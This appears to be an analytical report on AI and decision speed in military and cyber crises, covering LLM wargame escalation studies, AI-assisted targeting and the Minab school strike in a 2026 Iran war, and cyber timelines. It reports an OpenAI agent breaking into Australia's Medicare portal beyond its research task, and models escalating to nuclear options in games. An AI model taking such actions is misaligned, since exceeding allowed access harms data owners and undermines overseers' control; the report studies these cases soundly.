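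Payne's results for each scenario suggest that GPT-5.2's median peak under deadlines would fall from 900 to about 790, still far above 175, if it reflected only what the model chose in those two games. The accidents also illustrate a real danger, since a state that has already escalated so far has little room for a mistake.

The models were poor at predicting these late jumps. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini 3 Flash predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign. A forecast based on an opponent's past conduct can fail when a deadline changes what the opponent stands to lose.

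Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, his most alarming figure. But he counted every action that scored 450 or more, including threats to destroy cities, which score 850 even if nobody fires a weapon. Some of these games may therefore have involved only threats. Counting games instead of turns also makes rare choices look common. A model with an independent 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn would choose one at least once in 79% of 15-turn games.

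*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 76 escalation scenarios. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and asked every question five times. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

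This test also included GPT-5.2, and it let the researchers change the wording while keeping the scenario the same. In one version, they added that the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats or use by 4.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest rise, at 8.3 points, and five of the eight models showed no significant rise. Which country the models advised made a bigger difference. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States.

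Alarming language alone therefore seems to have a modest effect. Much of GPT-5.2's change in Payne's games probably came from the scoring and from conflicts that built up over many turns. The time limit may also have mattered, but the multiple-choice test had no deadline, so it didn't measure that effect.

### Models and human experts

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same problems to people, so their results cannot show whether models are more aggressive than officials. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, with similar teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

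In the game, many Chinese militia boats met an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The players advised the president on how to respond and whether to use a new AI weapon. In the second stage, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to deal with China's reaction.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the teams of human experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts by this measure. All three models were more likely than the experts to tell the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon, which is a form of restraint, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. The results are mixed, though Payne cites the study as evidence that models are significantly more aggressive than experts.

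Some instructions seem to have backfired. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. When Lamparth and colleagues included these priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, possibly because it gave more weight to the two goals ranked above avoiding escalation.

The simulated teams also hardly disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the teams' discussions. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. This is a serious weakness if a headquarters wants to use a model to test a plan. Kennedy moved away from an air strike during days of argument among his advisers. A quick simulated debate in which everyone agrees is a poor substitute for that kind of argument.

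A human team was more aggressive than an AI in a crisis game at George Mason University in December 2023. Each played the US National Security Council while China increased the pressure in the Taiwan Strait, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). The human team kept escalating and signalling that it was willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the conflict. The Institute praised the AI's broad and structured thinking but had concerns about its reliability. A single game cannot show how most experts or most models behave, but this one is a counterexample to the idea that AI always favours force.

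### Making models less escalatory

Users can reduce a model's tendency to escalate with simple changes. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. In some runs they lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. In others they added a short text to its instructions. They ran each version ten times:

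| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Write down how to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting worked far better than giving it research to read. It also eliminated nuclear actions, but the evidence for this is weak. The unmodified model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per run, or only about six across all ten runs. If most of those came from one or two runs, the drop to zero could easily be luck.

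Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's escalation score in a game is not a fixed trait. But they tested only one small model, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would score very well. Even when instructed to de-escalate, the model escalated as the days passed. Its average score on the final day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the instruction. Instructions can also push a model toward escalation, so an official who already wants a strike could ask it to write down the reasons for one.

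Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more restrained. Jensen and colleagues ran their test at a temperature of 1, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear option on others. An officer in a hurry who asks only once would not know that the next answer might be quite different. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

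An officer could ask a fast tool the same question five times in very little extra time and see whether its advice is stable. The repeated answers would not be an independent check, though.

The way a question is posed also affects what models recommend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and changed only the language the models reasoned in. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do if an official asked it directly for advice.

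### A game with a real clock

None of these games gave people an AI adviser and varied how long they had to decide. The crisis games include rival governments, allies and presidential orders, but their designers did not compare short deadlines with long ones. The experiments with aircraft silhouettes and simulated drone strikes set limits of a few seconds, but each participant made a narrow tactical choice alone.

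A direct test would place teams in the same crisis and randomly assign whether they had an AI adviser and whether they had thirty minutes or three hours to decide. Researchers would record when each team decided, how forceful the decision was, and whether the team skipped evidence it could still have obtained. If teams with the adviser had three hours but acted after one, the software would have led them to decide sooner than they had to. If they used the spare time to check the evidence, faster analysis would have helped them be careful. The opponent would also need to respond to the teams' choices instead of following a script, because an early strike and an early offer of talks have very different consequences.

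Such a test would need a lot of people. If half of the teams with three hours chose a military response, and a short deadline raised this to 70%, researchers would need about 90 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With teams as large as those of Lamparth and colleagues, that would take about 800 experts, nearly four times as many as they recruited. Testing whether an AI adviser changed the effect of the deadline by the same amount would take about four times that number. Researchers could reduce these numbers by having each team play several crises with different deadlines, but the teams would then learn from one crisis to the next.

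## What happened when AI sped up targeting in the 2026 Iran war?

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of their 2026 air campaign, using AI software to help choose and rank targets. The campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, is the largest recent case of accelerated military decision-making. American forces also destroyed a primary school, apparently because they mistook it for part of a naval base. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its investigation of the school strike.

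### From data to strike

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that the 18th Airborne Corps had tested in its exercises. Klare (2026) describes the main steps in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders could ask for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The software then identified the unit best placed to attack each target and drafted a plan, including the munitions to use. After a strike, it could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. According to the technology site The Decoder, the Guardian reported that Maven also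 took account of weapons stocks and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

Anthropic's language model Claude had been part of the system since late 2024, but accounts of its role differ. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), listed Claude's uses as intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers.

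Some later accounts credit the software with more than the early reporting supports. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It cites a Washington Post story of 4 March, but that story, partly reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), gives 1,000 as the number of targets the military struck. The Decoder's summary of the same reporting says the system suggested hundreds of targets. Some of the 1,000 may have been on American target lists for years.

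People still had to approve each target. Under the military's long-standing process, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI could cut work from hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

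### How fast was the campaign?

Several sources give running totals of the targets American forces had struck. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the same first-day figure as the Washington Post, which later put the total at 5,500 on 11 March. A White House accounting of 8 April, which Klare cites, gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Together they imply roughly the following pace:

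| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 11 days | 4,500 | 410 |
| Last 26 days | 7,500 | 290 |

Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data, describe the 13,000 as strikes rather than targets. The two counts could differ greatly because one target may need several strikes. By 11 March, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, about 1.8 per target. At that ratio, 13,000 targets would have taken about 23,000 strikes.

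Cooper called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, while Kane and Chaudhry say its tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion. AI cannot explain all of either increase, since the two wars also differed in weapons, forces and plans. Even a doubling is far less than the hundredfold saving in labour that the 18th Airborne Corps reported from its exercises. This gap is roughly what one would expect if software speeds up the planning while crews still have to load, fly and launch the weapons.

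The first day's pace also depended heavily on slow preparation. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to strike. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, and planners added hundreds more locations in the final weeks. The figure of 1,000 therefore measures how quickly American forces could attack a prepared list, and is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI could find a new target and staff could check it.

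The rapid strikes did not bring a quick victory. By July Cooper was telling his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

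### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. On the morning of 28 February, its teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to come and collect their children. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes a father who collected his son, headed to the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified 157 of those killed by name, including 123 children. Iranian state media have given higher totals.

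The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Washington Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Anonymous officials said a preliminary military investigation also found the United States responsible. President Donald Trump said in June that he did not think "it was us", and in July that a mistake or old intelligence might have been the cause. Airwars (2026) notes that, as of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base and had not officially admitted harming civilians.

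The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth in 2017. The school also had a website and years of posts online, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. If the target file still listed the building as part of the base, it was about ten years out of date.

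The reason the building was on the list is less certain. One of the Washington Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. In a letter demanding answers from the Pentagon, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that, according to US officials, Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data had shown the school as part of a military base. These accounts all point to bad information about the site, but they describe different mistakes.

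### The checks that failed

An official told the Associated Press that an American analyst had recognised the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs. According to The Decoder, the analyst's note sat in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. Kaine wrote that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Slow peacetime reviews had therefore failed too. More time does not help a reviewer catch an error if they reread the same old file every year without an independent source to check it against.

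The military may have had another chance to catch the error just before the war. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, but it repeats CNN's reporting, so the allegation still rests on CNN's three anonymous sources.

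If those sources are right, the strike closely fits the definition of premature action. The school's website and recent satellite images were available, and either could have changed the decision. Unlike a mobile missile launcher, the building could not move, so the military would have lost little by delaying the strike.

Checking the whole list would have taken longer. If each of 1,000 targets needed two hours of work, fifty analysts working ten-hour days would have needed four days, and the attackers might have lost the advantage of surprise. But commanders could have struck the recently checked sites first and held off on those with warnings. The United States and Israel also had some choice over the date, because they were starting the war rather than answering an attack that morning.

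Staff cuts had removed other safeguards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. A former branch chief there, quoted by the Associated Press, said this stopped the office's work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Central Command's civilian-casualty team had fallen from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times. A larger team might have found the school, but the lists were out of date before the cuts.

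Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, so a military that chooses to move faster can leave itself too little time for checks it could otherwise have made.

### Did AI cause the error?

There is no public evidence that Maven or Claude picked the school. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Klare, citing Central Command's preliminary assessment, writes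 that the school was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear.

AI could have contributed without choosing the target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, published in September and based on officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. The headline goes further than the article, which lists overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

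If that account is accurate, the staff made an error of omission. But the account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders did receive warnings. They could both be true if the warnings came from the database and reached different people from those relying on Maven. The Pentagon's report might settle this. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

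Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI mistook a school for a military site is too narrow, because such systems can also amplify existing failures. Faster targeting can multiply mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in every 1,000 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 a day makes a mistake about every ten days, while one that strikes 1,000 a day makes about one a day. The faster force needs a lower error rate to make the same number of mistakes, and it has less time to learn from one before the next.

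*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence from Maven's earlier use in Somalia to support its defenders' claim that it makes strikes more accurate. A rise in deaths after the software arrived would not prove that the software caused it, since the number or type of strikes may also have changed. Still, anyone who claims a gain in accuracy needs to count mistakes as well as targets.

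AI could also have helped to prevent the Minab strike. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that automatically compares military targets with public maps. The check would be independent because public maps do not rely on the DIA's files. A computer could run it on 1,000 targets without delaying the campaign for days. It would work only if someone had the authority to remove a target when the two sources disagreed, and used that authority.

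### Who made the decisions?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The military's position, which Cooper gave in March, is that people make the final decisions. This does not really answer the witnesses' concern, because a commander can approve every target and still have no realistic chance of noticing that one of the files is ten years old. Cooper did not say how long reviewers had for each target, how often they rejected one, or whether they could see the age of the intelligence.

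On the first day, forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers may have had much longer to check each one, because many people worked in parallel and much of the target list existed before the war. At that rate, a single office checking every target at the last minute would have quickly built up a backlog.

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A strike can be lawful and still anger a government whose help is needed to end the war. Minab shows how much political damage one strike can do. Iran's negotiators named their team "Minab 168", after the death toll reported by state media, and the national football team wore the number on their jackets at the World Cup.

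The last step of the cycle, observing the effect and learning from it, was much slower than the targeting. Analysts finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week of the strike, according to Cohen. The usual third stage, in which the DIA reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said an independent investigation had replaced it. That investigation reached Central Command in April. Cohen's sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checked the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decided.

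### The decision to go to war

The air campaign's speed does not show that Trump decided to attack Iran any faster. Maven's reported work began once someone wanted targets, and a president can take months to order an attack that his forces carry out in hours. The accounts of Maven's part in the war do not cover when Trump first considered attacking, what alternatives his advisers gave him, or whether any AI analysis reached him.

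Decades of contingency planning, thousands of hours of work on target lists and a rush of additions in the last weeks preceded the bombing, which suggests a slower process than the first day's strikes do. But these preparations do not show when Trump decided to go to war either, because armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments never choose to fight. To show that AI had shortened the political decision, historians would need to know when Trump's advisers first proposed the war, when he decided, and what analysis he saw in between. They would then need to compare this with similar decisions made without AI.

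AI targeting could still have influenced the decision to attack without speeding it up. Leaders who expect their forces to destroy 1,000 targets in a day may also expect a short war, and so be more willing to start one. Feldstein says leaders were surprised when the campaign's speed and scale did not bring the success they expected. He does not say this expectation led Trump to attack, and only records of the deliberations before 28 February could show whether it did.

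## Do faster tools make cyber crises more likely to escalate?

AI has made it faster to break into computer networks and to repair them, but there is little sign so far that it has made governments more likely to answer a cyberattack with force. Cyber crises have usually ended in accusations, sanctions or expelled diplomats. Automated counterattacks or hasty accusations could change that by leaving officials less time to find out who attacked them and why.

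A cyber crisis involves three partly independent processes, which can move at different speeds. The technical process includes breaking in, detecting the intruder and repairing the damage. Attribution means working out who was responsible, and the political process includes informing leaders and choosing a response. A security team can disconnect an infected computer without knowing who infected it, but a government needs to identify a culprit before it can retaliate. Faster repair may even slow the political process, because leaders have less reason to hurry once hospitals and power stations are working again.

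### Attack and repair times

Security vendors publish the best-known figures on real intrusions. CrowdStrike reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, down from 48 minutes in 2024. Mandiant, which Google owns, found that intruders in its 2024 cases went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. Both companies sell protection against intruders and draw on their own cases, so the figures are only a rough guide.

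The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, has tested how fast AI can attack without human help. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network's target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

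AI's cyber abilities have improved quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's earlier, weakly defended test network, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier rate would make the tasks almost three times as long after a year, and the later rate almost six times as long.

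Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main limits of the Zero Energy test. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders to respond to the intrusion. It was also small and unlike most companies' networks, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not expect the same results. A model that had to hide from a security team might take much longer than 15 hours, or fail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate evaluation that used real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top category, "Elite".

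Defenders have become faster too. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams entered autonomous systems that searched 54 million lines of code for flaws and wrote patches to fix them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA writes that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.

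The teams kept looking after the contest and had found 83 more flaws in real software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But a patch protects a system only once someone installs it. A hospital that tests every update for two weeks, in case it breaks a medical device, would save very little time if the patch took 45 minutes to write instead of a day.

### What analysts gain and miss

Most security teams have more alerts than they can investigate, so vendors sell AI assistants to sort them. Microsoft has run several studies of its own products. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's security assistant with 88 similar ones that had not. Adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster by the third month, but there was no significant difference in the first two. The third-month result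 was only just significant, and adopters may have hired more staff at the same time. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports a Microsoft trial that avoided that problem by assigning the assistant at random. Administrators who used it worked about 30% faster and were about 35% more accurate.

A later Microsoft trial shows how such a gain can come from checking less. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. With an AI's help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the AI makes no mistakes, and it falls to 3.1 if the AI is less accurate and more of the emails are malicious. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts did not judge individual emails significantly faster. About 83% of the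 gain came from letting the AI close the emails it judged harmless, so nobody had to read them.

To study automation bias, Bono labelled some malicious emails as harmless. Analysts who saw these false verdicts missed 46% of the emails, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. His figures suggest that it is still useful to have people review emails the AI has cleared, although he concludes that there is little point because they tend to agree with it. If the AI wrongly cleared 20 malicious emails and nobody reviewed them, all 20 would get through. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts would catch about 11 of them, and analysts who did not would catch about 17.

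An AI filter can also miss real attacks. In tests on simulated network activity, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that a language model closed about 90% of false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to about 3. But it closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had seen evidence of a real attack. A team using it would have far fewer alerts to review but might never learn about some intruders.

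Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker can let software try something and see what happens, but a defender who does the same might shut down a payroll system or an operating theatre. AI can therefore speed up attackers' technical work more than defenders', even if both have the same models.

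### How long does it take to name a culprit?

Investigators identify an attacker by comparing the malicious software, the computers used to control it and the choice of victim with earlier attacks and with secret intelligence. The time from discovery to public accusation has varied enormously:

| Incident | Came to light | Public accusation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | FBI blames North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 |
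| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Britain and the United States blame Russia's military, 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | US agencies call it "likely Russian", 5 January 2021 | 23 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | US names Russia's foreign intelligence service, 15 April 2021 | 123 |
| Albanian government | 15 July 2022 | Albania blames Iran, 7 September 2022 | 54 |
| Bybit | 21 February 2025 | FBI blames North Korea, 26 February 2025 | 5 |

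These figures include both the time a government takes to identify an attacker and any delay before it announces its conclusion, which can be long. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within four days for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The CIA had reached the same conclusion with high confidence by November 2017, according to the Washington Post, but the White House waited until February 2018 to say so, and faster analysis could not have shortened those last three months.

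The Sony hackers destroyed data and leaked private emails before the release of a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The United States accused North Korea quickly, partly because it had prepared for years. The New York Times later reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks since well before the attack, which helped convince President Barack Obama that North Korea was responsible. In the SolarWinds case, by contrast, the slowest step was noticing the intrusion. Spies had entered the company's systems by September 2019 and reached its customers, including US government departments, through a software update the following spring. Nobody exposed the operation until December 2020.

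The FBI accused North Korea five days after thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions probably explains this speed better than AI does, because it let investigators watch the thieves move the money and connect them with earlier North Korean thefts. The FBI also wanted to act quickly so that other exchanges would block the funds.

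AI developers can sometimes see an attack from the attacker's side. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude and spent ten days investigating. It announced in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic had records of the attackers' requests to Claude, which the victims would not have had. But those records would not exist in the same form if attackers ran a model on their own computers, and outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's evidence.

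None of these cases shows that AI has shortened the time a government takes to accuse another, and AI could make attribution harder. Investigators often treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it. Suppose a state and a criminal gang are at first equally likely culprits, and 90% of state attacks but only 5% of criminal ones look sophisticated. An attack that looks sophisticated then has a 95% chance of coming from the state. If cheap AI tools made 45% of criminal attacks look sophisticated, that chance would fall to 67%.

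In November 2026 the NCSC reported that attackers were widely using freely available AI hacking tools together with cheap models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). When many groups use the same tools, finding one on a victim's network is weaker evidence of who put it there. AISI found that models anyone can download and run trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, although it warned that this might not hold for the newest jump in ability.

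### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything.

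The breach itself happened between about four and five in the morning. The Australian prime minister's office learned of it three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Step | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
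| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare's systems | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 10 to 11 September | 35 hours |
| The team confirms the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 15 to about 19 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. Its staff found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, and better software could perhaps have found it sooner. But the company then took at least 29 more days to tell the victim, Services Australia, and sent the warning to an address for public tips that the agency checked once a day. Faster analysis would not have fixed either problem, but a 72-hour notice rule and a staffed phone line might have.

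Nobody had to investigate who was behind the breach, because OpenAI named itself. The political response followed quickly once the news reached the top of government. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that by 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

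Australia was dealing with a company from an allied country, and it learned of the intrusion and the explanation for it at the same time. If its own staff had found the intrusion first, they would have seen an unknown intruder taking government health data, as a foreign spy might. Officials who have to decide within a week whether a rival is preparing something worse can't use an explanation that arrives three months late.

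### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

The record so far is reassuring. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, 2019) counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that states mostly used them for spying, pressure and covert signals, and kept them below the level of armed conflict. None of the attacks in the attribution table led the victim to use military force. The United States instead imposed sanctions over Sony, NotPetya and SolarWinds, and expelled ten Russian diplomats over SolarWinds. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran.

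The clearest exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, shortly after stopping an attempted cyberattack. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the attempt gave Israel another target rather than a reason to start fighting. A month later, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump called off an air strike, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

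Several things may explain this restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), stress practical obstacles. A state usually needs months of secret preparation to get into an important network, and the effects are often limited and hard to predict, so it may not have a suitable cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate.

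AI weakens the argument that cyberattacks take too long to prepare to be used for escalation in a crisis. If a model can enter a well-secured network in 15 hours, leaders could choose a target after the crisis has begun. Zero Energy is only weak evidence that they could do this against a real opponent, because nobody was actively defending the network and the attackers did not have to produce a particular effect at a particular time. Even so, preparation that once took months may soon take days. The public's reluctance to answer a cyberattack with bombs does not depend on how fast the attack was.

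The record is also too short to rule out a rare disaster. If none of 272 operations had led to military retaliation, the true risk could still be as high as about 1% per operation. States also choose their targets with the likely reaction in mind, so past attacks provide little evidence about the risk when a state misjudges that reaction.

### Cyber threats to nuclear command

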